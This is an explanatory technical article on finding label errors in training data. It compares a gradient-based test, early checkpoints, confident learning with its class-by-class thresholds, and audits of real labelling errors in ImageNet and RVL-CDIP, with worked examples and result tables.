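The test uses an example's gradient, which has one number for each parameter of the network, measuring how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on that example. Once the network has fitted a label, all these numbers are small, whether the label is right or wrong, but their distribution over the parameters still differs. In each layer, the gradient combines the activations, which depend mainly on the picture, with an error signal, which depends on the label. A cat labelled "dog" therefore has the activations of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its gradient looks like neither a typical cat's nor a typical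 dog's. If the label is changed to "cat", the activations and error signal match again.

To apply this, Li and colleagues take the gradient g for selected layers near the end of the network, about 2.95 million parameters in one of the two networks. They drop the signs and divide by the total, which leaves only the pattern:

q(y) = |g(y)| ÷ (sum of all entries of |g(y)|)

Here y is the label used to compute the loss. They then average the patterns of all the examples that carry each label, which gives one mean pattern μ for each class. The margin measures how much better an example's pattern fits the class y than any other class, where cos is the cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns):

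m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − the largest cos(q(y), μ_c) among the other classes c

Finally, they take the other class that the example resembles most, call it a, and recompute the gradient as if a were the label. They flag the example if m(a) is greater than m(y). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cat labelled "dog" has a similarity of 0.60 to the mean dog pattern and 0.65 to the mean cat pattern, so its margin is −0.05. With the label "cat", the similarities are 0.80 to cats and 0.55 to the next closest class, so the margin is 0.25. The test flags the picture and proposes "cat". No one has to choose a threshold, because the test compares two margins for the same example.

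On the two sets of human labels with about 40% errors, the test found 72% and 45% of the wrong labels with one network, and 61% and 31% with the other. At least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Li and colleagues checked that the pattern of sizes is what matters. On CIFAR-10, keeping the signs lowered AUROC from 0.965 to 0.765, and skipping the division lowered it to 0.784.

They also compared the test with confident learning, training four new networks for the latter, each for ten passes over three quarters of the data. The table gives the AUROC of three versions of self-confidence and of the gradient test, all for the same type of network.

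| Labels | Wrong | Self-confidence, finished model | Self-confidence, four-fold cross-validation | Gradient test, finished model | Self-confidence, after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, careful human labels | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.989 | 0.958 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
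| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.932 |

Over eleven sets of noisy labels, the mean AUROC was 0.969 for cross-validation and 0.958 for the gradient test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gradient test was more precise (0.94 against 0.85), but it usually flagged fewer examples. The difference in recall is largest where human errors are scarce, which is probably the most common situation. Li and colleagues gave each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures the label chosen by one random annotator, which made about 5% of the labels wrong. The gradient test found 24% of these errors, while confident learning found about 66%, estimated from its precision and the number of examples it flagged.

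The four extra trainings took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, and the gradient test took 14 seconds for 5,000 pictures. Li and colleagues describe the gradient test as about a hundred times faster, but the four trainings yield predictions for all 50,000 pictures. Testing all 50,000 gradients takes 146 seconds, which is only about nine times faster than the four trainings.

The gradient test is much weaker on text. Li and colleagues trained three language models on text tasks with close to 40% wrong labels. Once the models had fitted these labels, the test flagged only 1–12% of the examples in nearly every case, and its mean AUROC was 0.723. The comparison with cross-validation covers only images. For now, the test looks most useful for someone who has a finished image classifier and can't easily retrain it.

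### Early checkpoints

The last column of the table suggests that a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, could replace cross-validation and require less computation. Self-confidence from a checkpoint saved after two passes had a slightly higher AUROC than four-fold cross-validation on all five sets of labels, although its predictions were in-sample. The network had been trained on each wrong label only twice and had not yet fitted it. The result supports the idea behind Müller and Markert's early stopping, at least for networks that start with good visual features and so need little training to recognise a cat.

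It is hard to know which checkpoint to use. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, the same networks predicted only about half of their training labels after two passes. When 40% of the examples were mislabelled, the gradient test flagged about 53% of them all at that checkpoint, because it also flagged correct labels that the network had not learned yet. TracIn depends less on a single checkpoint because it adds up how strongly each example influences its own loss over several checkpoints. With five checkpoints, its AUROC was 0.987 on the careful human labels but only 0.842 with 58.4% random errors. For text, when cross-validation would take too long, *Annotation Error Detection* recommends Datamap Confidence, which uses one model's predictions after each pass.

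### What held-out predictions leave unsolved

Cross-validation only keeps a model from training on the labels it will be used to check. If 20% of the Fashion-MNIST labels were wrong, each of the four networks would still train on about 9,000 wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl warned that a filter built from noisy data is bound to make mistakes, and their land-cover results support this. Their majority filter missed 5% of the wrong labels when 3.5% of the labels were corrupted, and 37% when 29.4% were corrupted.

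Memorisation can still do harm here, because a network that has memorised wrong labels in its training folds predicts new examples less well. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 with 60% random errors, using ten rounds of cross-validation. When they trained the whole network on the noisy labels, confident learning had an F1 of 0.765 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). When they left a pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features, the F1 was 0.971. They suggest that in the first case the networks overfitted the wrong labels. Li and colleagues also trained the whole network, but stopped after ten passes through the data, and their figures for confident learning at the same error rate work out to an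 F1 of about 0.94. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the short training may not fully explain the higher score. Still, it seems unwise to train the fold models for as long as a final model.

Systematic errors are harder to find because they occur in every fold. Suppose 40% of the maples in CIFAR-100 are labelled "oak" and the rest are labelled correctly. A network trained on the other folds learns these proportions, so it gives a wrong "oak" label a probability of about 0.4, not far below the 0.6 it gives a correct "maple". Li and colleagues created such errors by moving 40% of the labels in every class to one related class. Self-confidence from cross-validation had an AUROC of 0.691 on these errors, compared with 0.925 on human labels with a similar error rate. The gradient test still reached 0.935.

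People make such errors too. *Annotation Error Detection* examined 293 corrected errors in news articles where annotators had marked the names of people, places and organisations. The annotators had labelled some sports teams as places in one article and as organisations in another. Among errors of medium difficulty, comparing predictions with labels found 82% of the plain mistakes but only 31% of these inconsistencies. Counting how often the same words carry different labels, which needs no model, found 63% of the inconsistencies. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting many similar wrong labels.

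Duplicates can undermine the separation between folds. If two copies of a scanned letter are both wrongly labelled "memo" and fall into different folds, the network used to check one copy has trained on the other and may have memorised the wrong label. (If the other copy is labelled correctly, the leak makes the error easier to find.) In the collection of scanned documents that Larson and Leach checked, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, rising to 82% among product specifications. The validation pages overlapped with the training set to nearly the same extent, so the copies are spread throughout the collection and another random split would not separate them. It is less clear how much this would hurt a detector, because the categories with the most duplicates were not the ones with the most errors. Letters had the highest error rate, but only 11.9%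 of those in the test set had a copy in the training set.

The usual remedy is to put all copies of an example into the same fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises grouping copies before splitting the data, and treating altered versions of an example as copies too. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of language models scored an AUROC close to 1.0 on held-out data, even in a control test where it should have found nothing. Identical or nearly identical activations had ended up in different folds, and grouping them removed the leak. Large groups, however, reduce the number of independent units, as *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) notes for radio recordings that are cut into many segments but kept whole when the data is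 split. For example, a thousand segments from ten recordings would count as ten units.

Holding examples out also leaves less data for training. With four folds, each model trains on 75% of the data, and with ten folds, on 90%. This matters most for small classes. The land-cover data contain only 15 places with broadleaf deciduous forest, and after Brodley and Friedl set aside test data and one fold, about ten remained for training. *Annotation Error Detection* found in preliminary tests that holding back another fold to calibrate the model's confidences hurt detection more than calibration helped. Müller and Markert say their own tool should handle small datasets more accurately because it needs no split, but they did not compare the two approaches directly.

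Using more folds gives each model more training data but takes longer, because each fold needs its own training run. Going from four folds to ten gives each model a fifth more data but requires two and a half times as many runs. Srikanth and colleagues' ten rounds took 40 hours on one graphics processor, while the simple classifier on a pretrained network took two hours.

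## Confident learning and its class-by-class thresholds

Plain disagreement flags every example whose predicted class differs from its given label. It works badly if the model is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose a model gives "sneaker" an average probability of 0.97 on pictures labelled "sneaker", but gives "shirt" an average of only 0.60 on pictures labelled "shirt", because shirts look like pullovers and coats. A picture labelled "shirt" that gets 0.45 for shirt and 0.50 for pullover is then fairly ordinary, but plain disagreement flags it.

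*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a model's probabilities for one class are so inflated that it predicts that class for every example. Flagging every example whose label differs from the prediction would then flag everything in the other classes. Their method avoids this by comparing each probability with an average for that class.

### The class-conditional assumption

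Confident learning assumes that label noise is "at random", which many researchers call class-conditional: the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class but not on the individual example. For an input x, a given label i and a true label j:

p(given = i | true = j, x) = p(given = i | true = j)

This implies that annotators are no more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar when the photo is blurred than when it is sharp, which is doubtful. Northcutt and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for many datasets.

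Under this assumption, a single table describes all the errors. Each cell holds the joint probability p(given = i, true = j), the share of the dataset that carries label i and belongs to class j. The diagonal cells, where i = j, cover the correctly labelled examples, and the others cover the mislabelled ones. Confident learning estimates this table and uses it to pick out likely mislabelled examples.

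### Thresholds and counts

The method needs only the given labels and the out-of-sample probabilities, so it works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities. Let pⱼ(x) be the model's predicted probability that example x belongs to class j.

1. For each class j, compute a threshold tⱼ, the mean of pⱼ(x) over all examples that carry the label j. This is their mean self-confidence. If three pictures labelled "cat" have cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the threshold for cat is 0.7.
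2. For each example, find the classes that pass, meaning those with pⱼ(x) ≥ tⱼ.
3. If one class j passes and the given label is i, add 1 to the cell C(i, j) of a count matrix. If several classes pass, use the most probable of them. If none passes, leave the example out.

Northcutt and colleagues call the count matrix C the confident joint. (Their pseudocode handles ties slightly differently from their formula. It takes the most probable class overall, even if that class did not pass its own threshold.)

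Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for cat and 0.9 for dog, and there are no other classes:

| Given label | Cat | Dog | Plain disagreement | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.75 | 0.25 | Flagged | Counted as a cat labelled "dog" |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | Flagged | Left out |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | Flagged | Left out |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Not flagged | Counted as a correct "dog" |

The method counts the first picture because 0.75 is a high probability for cat with this model. It doesn't count the third, even though its probability for dog is 0.80, because the model gives pictures labelled "dog" an average probability of 0.9 for that class. Leaving out uncertain examples also gives some protection against pictures that belong to none of the classes, if the model spreads its probability for them over many classes.

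The thresholds can also make the method flag more examples than plain disagreement does. With many classes, a threshold can be well below 0.5, so a class can pass its threshold without being the most probable class. Suppose the thresholds were 0.6 for projectile and 0.3 for missile. A picture labelled "projectile" with predicted probabilities of 0.5 for projectile and 0.4 for missile would count as an error because only missile passes its threshold, even though the predicted class matches the label. In ImageNet, confident learning counted 645 missiles labelled "projectile", while plain disagreement counted 494.

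### From counts to a joint distribution

The counts leave out some examples, and perhaps more in one class than in another. The method corrects for this by scaling each row to match the number of examples that carry that label:

Q(i, j) = [C(i, j) ÷ total of row i] × [number of examples labelled i ÷ n]

Here n is the size of the dataset, and Q(i, j) is the estimated joint probability. Northcutt and colleagues illustrate the calculation with dogs, foxes and cows. Each cell below gives the count, followed by the estimated share of the dataset.

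| Given label | Truly dog | Truly fox | Truly cow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 (0.25) | 40 (0.10) | 20 (0.05) | 160 (0.40) |
| fox | 56 (0.14) | 60 (0.15) | 0 (0) | 116 (0.29) |
| cow | 32 (0.08) | 12 (0.03) | 80 (0.20) | 124 (0.31) |

The counts add up to 400. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 pictures, with 400 labelled "dog", 290 "fox" and 310 "cow". Foxes labelled "dog" then make up 40/160 × 400/1,000 = 0.10 of the dataset, or about 100 pictures. The six cells off the diagonal add up to 0.40, so the method estimates that 400 labels are wrong. The first column adds up to 0.47, so the method estimates that there are about 470 dogs, although only 400 pictures are labelled "dog". About 30% of the dogs (0.14/0.47) are labelled "fox".

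In this example, the counting step left out 600 pictures. The scaling assumes that wrong labels are as common among them as among the counted pictures with the same label. That is a strong assumption, because the model was less confident about the 600 pictures than about the counted ones.

A large cell off the diagonal can also reveal a problem with the classes themselves. In ImageNet, one of the ten largest such cells was for pictures labelled "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, that seemed to belong to a second class also named "maillot". Another was for bathtubs labelled "tub", a label that also fits them. Relabelling individual pictures would not solve either problem.

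### Choosing the examples to remove

The table of shares gives the number of errors of each kind, but not which examples they are. Northcutt and colleagues tested four ways to choose them, besides plain disagreement:

- The rule they use by default flags the examples counted off the diagonal. In the animal dataset, these are 160 pictures.
- Pruning by class takes the estimated number of errors for each given label and removes that many examples with the lowest self-confidence. It would remove 150 pictures labelled "dog", 140 labelled "fox" and 110 labelled "cow".
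- Pruning by noise rate treats each cell separately. For foxes labelled "dog", it removes the 100 pictures labelled "dog" with the largest difference between the fox and dog probabilities. For cows labelled "dog", it removes the 50 with the largest difference between cow and dog.
- The combined rule removes only those examples that pruning by class and pruning by noise rate both select.

MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, describe a simpler version of pruning by noise rate that ranks the pictures labelled "dog" by their fox probability alone. Fox probability minus dog probability is a better measure when a picture could be either animal. A picture with 0.50 for fox and 0.45 for dog has a higher fox probability than one with 0.48 for fox and 0.05 for dog, but its label is less suspicious.

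Confident learning, unlike Müller and Markert's tool, estimates the number of errors itself, so it is better suited to automatic removal, provided the estimate is good.

Removing examples can leave some classes with too few. In the animal dataset, about 250 of an estimated 470 dogs have the right label. Northcutt and colleagues therefore give each remaining example of class i the weight Q(true = i)/Q(i, i) in the final training. The weight for dogs is 0.47/0.25 = 1.88, so the 250 remaining dogs count as much as 470 would.

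The method was released as cleanlab, a free Python library. Its main function for finding label errors takes the given labels and the predicted probabilities and returns the suspicious examples. It offers the four rules above, with plain disagreement labelled a "simple baseline". The function's documented default is pruning by noise rate, whereas the paper's default is flagging the examples counted off the diagonal. Two experiments that report using confident learning may therefore have removed different examples.

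### When confident learning finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the examples in the off-diagonal cells are exactly the mislabelled ones. Their first theorem assumes ideal probabilities, meaning that the model's predicted probabilities for every example of a class equal the rates at which that class receives each label.

Suppose a dataset has 100 dresses and 100 shirts, and annotators gave 20% of each the other label. An ideal model gives every dress 0.8 for "dress" and 0.2 for "shirt", whatever its given label, and does the reverse for every shirt. The label "dress" is on 80 dresses and 20 shirts, so its threshold is

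t = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The threshold for "shirt" is the same. Every dress passes the dress threshold and fails the shirt threshold, so the method counts the 20 dresses labelled "shirt" as errors and the other 80 as correct. It also sorts the shirts correctly. The theorem also requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other, and the correct label to be the most common one within each class. Plain disagreement also finds every error under these conditions.

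The thresholds help when the model's probabilities are wrong for a whole class. Suppose the model's outputs for "dress" are all a fifth of what they should be, so they are 0.16 for pictures of dresses and 0.04 for pictures of shirts, while its outputs for "shirt" stay at 0.2 and 0.8. The model now predicts "shirt" for every picture. Plain disagreement flags the 80 correctly labelled dresses and misses the 20 dresses labelled "shirt". But the dress threshold also falls to a fifth, 0.136, so every dress still passes it and confident learning still finds exactly the 40 errors. The outputs no longer add up to 1, but this doesn't change the result. The same argument works if the model adds a constant to every output for a class.

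The main theorem allows a different error in each probability. It has three conditions:

- Each label is more common in its own class than in any other.
- No example passes more than one threshold.
- Apart from any shift shared by the whole class, the error in each probability is random, equally likely in either direction, and smaller than the distance between the ideal probability and the threshold.

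The first condition rules out errors so common that a classifier would swap two classes.

The method tolerates errors in the predicted probabilities because it uses only whether each probability is above or below the threshold. In the example, the dress probability of a real dress can drop from 0.8 to 0.68, and its shirt probability can rise from 0.2 to just under 0.68, without changing the count. The proof also assumes that the errors are the same on average for examples labelled "dress" as for all examples. A model that has memorised its training labels violates this assumption, because it raises the probability of whichever label each example carries. This is one reason the method needs out-of-sample probabilities.

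The margin can be much smaller than in this example. The dress threshold is below 0.8 only because the 20 shirts labelled "dress" lower the average. If no shirt had that label, the threshold would equal the ideal probability for a dress, and a dress only slightly below average would fail it. The method is therefore likely to miss some errors whose true class has a clean label. Northcutt and colleagues' formula makes the threshold and the ideal probability equal in this case, although they write that the two always differ.

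### The original CIFAR-10 experiments

Northcutt and colleagues added label errors to CIFAR-10 using randomly generated tables of error rates, so the errors were class-conditional by design. They obtained the probabilities by four-fold cross-validation with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and averaged the results over ten trials. In the tests below, every class could be mislabelled as any other, at different rates.

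| Rule | Precision, 20% wrong | Recall, 20% wrong | Precision, 40% wrong | Recall, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Counted off the diagonal | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Pruning by class | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Pruning by noise rate | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

In a set of 50,000 pictures with 10,000 wrong labels, plain disagreement finds 9,800 of the errors but also flags about 7,700 correct labels. The default rule flags only about 4,200 correct labels, but it misses 1,400 errors instead of 200. If the conditions of the main theorem had held, precision and recall would both have been 1. The errors were class-conditional, as the theorem requires, so the predicted probabilities were probably too inaccurate to meet its conditions.

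The estimated joint distribution was close to the true one in most cells, but some errors were large. In a test with 40% wrong labels, over 80% of the cells were within 0.005 of their true value. But the method estimated that cars labelled "plane" made up 2.6% of the dataset, when the true figure was 0.5%. Pruning by noise rate would therefore have targeted about 1,300 pictures for removal, when only about 250 were cars labelled "plane".

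With 20% of the labels wrong, a network trained on all the data reached a test accuracy of 78.4%. First removing every example whose label disagreed with the model's prediction raised this to 89.6%, and using the default rule instead raised it to 91.1%. With 40% wrong, the figures were 60.2%, 83.9% and 86.7%. The thresholds therefore added 1.5 to 3 points to the much larger gain from removing all disagreements. Some of that larger gain may come from co-teaching, a technique used in the final training in which two networks help each other avoid wrong labels, but co-teaching without any removal reached only 81.2% and 62.9% in the two cases. With 70% of the labels wrong, no method tested exceeded 42%.

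### Failure modes

Confident learning can go wrong in two ways, which *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) expresses in terms of the error ε in a probability. Let p* be the ideal probability and j the example's true class.

- The probability of the true class is too low to pass its threshold: εⱼ < tⱼ − pⱼ*. The method then fails to count the example under its true class, so it can miss a wrong label.
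- The probability of some other class k is high enough to pass: εₖ ≥ tₖ − pₖ*. The method can then count the example under the wrong class and flag a correct label.

Several of the flagged examples whose labels people had confirmed as correct were hard to recognise. One showed only a small part of an old sewing machine. Another was labelled as an aeroplane but showed the view from the cockpit, with only part of the nose visible. Others included a badly drawn 5 and a drinking straw that served as a pole in a model village. These are all false alarms, so they don't show how many label errors the method misses.

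A model that ignores important information can cause the same kind of false alarm. In the 2019 paper, Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that averages word vectors. One of the most suspicious examples was a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The method suggested five stars because the classifier can't recognise sarcasm, but the one-star label is almost certainly right.

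The thresholds cannot correct such mistakes, because they adjust for a bias shared by a whole class, not for a single overconfident prediction. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* argues that a network's ordinary output probabilities measure its certainty poorly, since the network can give a class a high probability with little basis. The paper replaces them with probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with different units switched off and averages the results. On four image datasets with planted errors between similar classes, methods based on these probabilities found errors more accurately than standard confident learning.

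## How well the detectors find real labelling errors

An experimenter who flips labels at random knows which ones are wrong, so scoring a detector is simple. But random flips are easier to find than people's mistakes, which tend to involve similar classes and hard examples and follow patterns a model can learn.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of label errors, and had each detector flag as many pictures as there were wrong labels. Their best all-round detector missed 7.2% of the wrong labels when 20% of all labels were randomly wrong, and 5.7% when 50% were. With human labels, 40% of them wrong, it missed 12.6%, about twice the rate expected from the random-error results. With more careful human labels, 9% of them wrong, it missed 23.4%, though part of that increase probably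 comes from the errors being rarer.

Confident learning doesn't always do worse on human labelling errors than on random ones. Srikanth and colleagues tested it on human labels, 17% of which were wrong. With a fully trained network, which they suspect of overfitting, its F1 was higher on the human labels (0.881) than on random errors (0.765). With a simple classifier on unchanged features, it did worse on the human labels (0.866) than on random errors (0.971).

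### Who decides that a label is wrong

When label errors occur naturally, someone has to decide which labels are wrong. In their 2021 study of ten widely used test sets, Northcutt and colleagues showed crowd workers the examples whose labels confident learning had flagged. Five workers looked at each example and chose the given label, the label the method suggested, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it, either alone or together with the suggested label.

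| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDb film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Twenty Newsgroups | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average over all ten datasets, 51% of flagged examples were confirmed as mislabelled. A low share can mean that there were few errors to find, as in MNIST, but Twenty Newsgroups also had few confirmed errors (1.1% of its test set), and nearly all its flagged examples were mislabelled.

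These shares don't measure how many errors confident learning missed, so experts examined one flagged and one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, except for 66 classes with no flagged image. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers. At least two experts judged each image and settled any disagreements together. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Confident learning had flagged only about 11% of ImageNet's validation images, so these rates imply that it had found roughly a quarter of the errors.

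The share of errors that confident learning found depends on what counts as an error. The experts thought that both the given label and another one applied in more than half of the unflagged images they counted as errors. If only images with a single, different correct label count, confident learning found about 40% of the errors, although this estimate is based on only 32 unflagged images. Estimates of ImageNet's overall error rate vary for the same reason. The crowd workers confirmed errors in about 6% of all images, Guo's annotators put the rate at 11.1%, and the expert review suggests nearly 20%.

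### The RVL-CDIP audit

In the RVL-CDIP collection of scanned documents, Larson and Leach could count the missed errors directly, because seven student volunteers had compared every page with written criteria for each category and marked its label as right, wrong or unsure. The review took about two years. The project lead checked every "wrong" and "unsure" verdict and a sample of the others. On 1,500 pages used to measure agreement between reviewers, Fleiss's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

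Larson and Leach then compared confident learning with the review on the 40,000 test pages. The reviewers had found errors in 4,317 labels and remained unsure about another 402, for a total of 4,719 (11.8%) if both groups count as wrong. The probabilities came from eleven models trained on a separate split of 320,000 pages, so they were out-of-sample without cross-validation. The table shows results for five of the models, with the cleanlab library's default settings.

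| Model | Accuracy on given labels | Estimated share of wrong labels | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| VGG-16 (image) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| LayoutLM (text and image) | 93.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text and image) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |

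Across all eleven models, confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, but the true share was two to six times as large. The flagged pages contained 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. With LayoutLMv3, the method flagged about 880 pages, and 500 of them had wrong labels. It missed the other 4,200 errors.

Plain disagreement found more errors, with a recall of 23.5% to 38.4% and a precision of 38.3% to 53.3%. But it can flag only the labels that the model disagrees with. LayoutLMv3 disagreed with only 5.2% of the labels, so it would have found less than half of the errors even if it had been right every time. Ranking the pages by label-quality score avoids this limit. Among the 4,719 pages with the lowest scores, 34.5% to 40.0% had wrong labels, about three times as many as in a random selection.

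The main problem seems to be systematic errors. When the reviewers could move a "letter" to another category, that category was "memo" 84% of the time, and the same mistakes occur in the training, validation and test pages. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to call such memos letters.

| Category | Wrong labels | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
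| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 0.32 |

These figures are averages over the eleven models. A reviewer who went by the number of flags would spend more time on presentations than on letters, even though letters have five times as many errors.

A more accurate model may be worse at finding label errors, because it learns the mistaken convention more faithfully. LayoutLMv3 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models and found the fewest errors. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. Of 34 models, NASNet was the most accurate on the original labels of these images but ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This comparison may be somewhat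 biased, because another small network, ResNet-50, was used to help select the images and suggest the corrections.

Confident learning had low recall on RVL-CDIP even for the pages that reviewers could relabel. The reviewers found a replacement label for only 1,166 of the 4,719 wrongly labelled pages, and confident learning detected 11.1% to 26.1% of these, compared with 10.3% to 22.3% of the rest. So the low recall isn't explained by the many pages that have no single correct category because they belong to none of the 16, or to several.

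A better objection is that Larson and Leach wrote the criteria themselves, since the collection came without any, and they say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear. Some of the "errors" may therefore be pages that the original labellers classified using a different definition. A detector is unlikely to find those, because it learns the categories only from the labels.

Checking a random sample was a much better way to estimate how many labels are wrong. An earlier review of 1,000 training pages from each category gave an estimated error rate of 8.1%, excluding pages that fit more than one category. The full review, counted the same way, found 9.0%.

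### Which parts of a detector matter

Pickler and colleagues describe a detector as a combination of three choices: whether the model trains on the examples it scores, how to measure disagreement between its output and the label, and how to combine measurements from different points in training. Müller and Markert's tool, for example, uses predictions on the examples the model trained on, measures disagreement by self-confidence, and takes its measurements only from the final network.

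The combination that did best overall uses in-sample predictions and averages them over all the passes through the data. It then compares the given label with its strongest rival:

score = log(p̄_other ÷ p̄_given)

Here p̄_given is the average probability of the given label, and p̄_other is the highest average probability of any other class. If the averages for picture 42018 were 0.60 for dress and 0.15 for pullover, the score would be log 4, or about 1.4. A score above zero means that the model gave another class a higher average probability than the given label.

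The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each detector missed when it picked as many examples as there were errors. A miss rate of 30% therefore also means that 30% of the picked labels were correct. In the "paired" errors, all mislabelled examples of a class are given the label of the same other class. Clothing1M and Food-101N are collections of photographs with naturally occurring labelling errors.

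| Detector | CIFAR-10, random, 20% | CIFAR-10, paired, 20% | CIFAR-10, human, 9% | CIFAR-10, human, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence, end of training | 9.0 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Self-confidence, averaged probabilities | 7.6 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Margin, averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
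| Plain disagreement, cross-validation | 9.3 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| Confident learning, cross-validation | 15.0 | 23.8 | 41.6 | 20.5 | 38.3 | 60.1 |

Averaging helped most on the careful human labels and on Food-101N, where it cut the misses by about a quarter. Using the margin instead of self-confidence usually gave a further, smaller gain, but not on Food-101N. No detector was best in every test. In one Clothing1M class, which has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, most detectors did no better than picking at random.

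The confident-learning row uses pruning by noise rate. The comparison is a little unfair to confident learning, which selects a set of examples and is not designed to fill a fixed quota. Pickler and colleagues therefore also used the averaged margin to pick exactly as many examples as confident learning had flagged. On Food-101N, the averaged margin missed 27% of the errors and confident learning missed 52%. On the careful human labels for CIFAR-10, they missed 31% and 42% respectively.

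Cross-validation often made the other detectors worse. A version that averages the margins themselves missed 23.9% of the errors in the careful human labels with in-sample predictions and 25.7% with cross-validation. On the paired errors, it missed 8.3% and 18.7%. Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested: each fold's model has less training data, and one model may be more confident than another, which would distort a ranking that mixes their scores.

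Confident learning usually needed held-out predictions. On the careful human labels, it missed 77% of the errors with in-sample predictions and 42% with cross-validation. Cross-validation also helped detectors that use only predictions from the end of training, if the network had memorised its labels. On a dataset of human movements recorded as numbers, the margin at the end of training missed 32% of the errors in-sample and 26% with cross-validation. But averaging the in-sample margins over the whole of training reduced the share missed to 8%.

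Someone who can record a model's predictions throughout training can therefore often skip cross-validation, at least for images and tables. Pickler and colleagues didn't test text. They also stopped each training run at the point where accuracy on validation data was highest, which limited memorisation in most of their experiments. The results don't apply to a trained model if nobody saved its predictions during training.

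### What calibration changed

Chibane and colleagues tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by crude rules, with 3% to 50% of the labels wrong. They ran each detector with and without calibrating the confidences first, removed the most suspicious examples, trained a linear classifier on the rest and measured its performance on correctly labelled test data.

Their main calibration method, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence with an estimate of how often predictions at that level are right. It reduced the final classifier's test loss on 12 to 15 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector, and increased it on one to four. The size of the effect varied greatly. The table shows balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) when the detector ranked examples by training loss, as Müller and Markert's tool in effect does.

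| Dataset | No filtering | Filtering, uncalibrated | Filtering, calibrated | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Spambase (spam emails) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

On the first three datasets, filtering helped only with calibration, which made it almost as good as perfect filtering. Calibration also stopped the detectors from removing examples from small classes faster than those from large ones. In a collection of text messages, the five most suspicious examples before calibration were all labelled "spam", the rarer class, and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, four of the top five were labelled "legitimate", and two of these were clearly advertisements for a phone.

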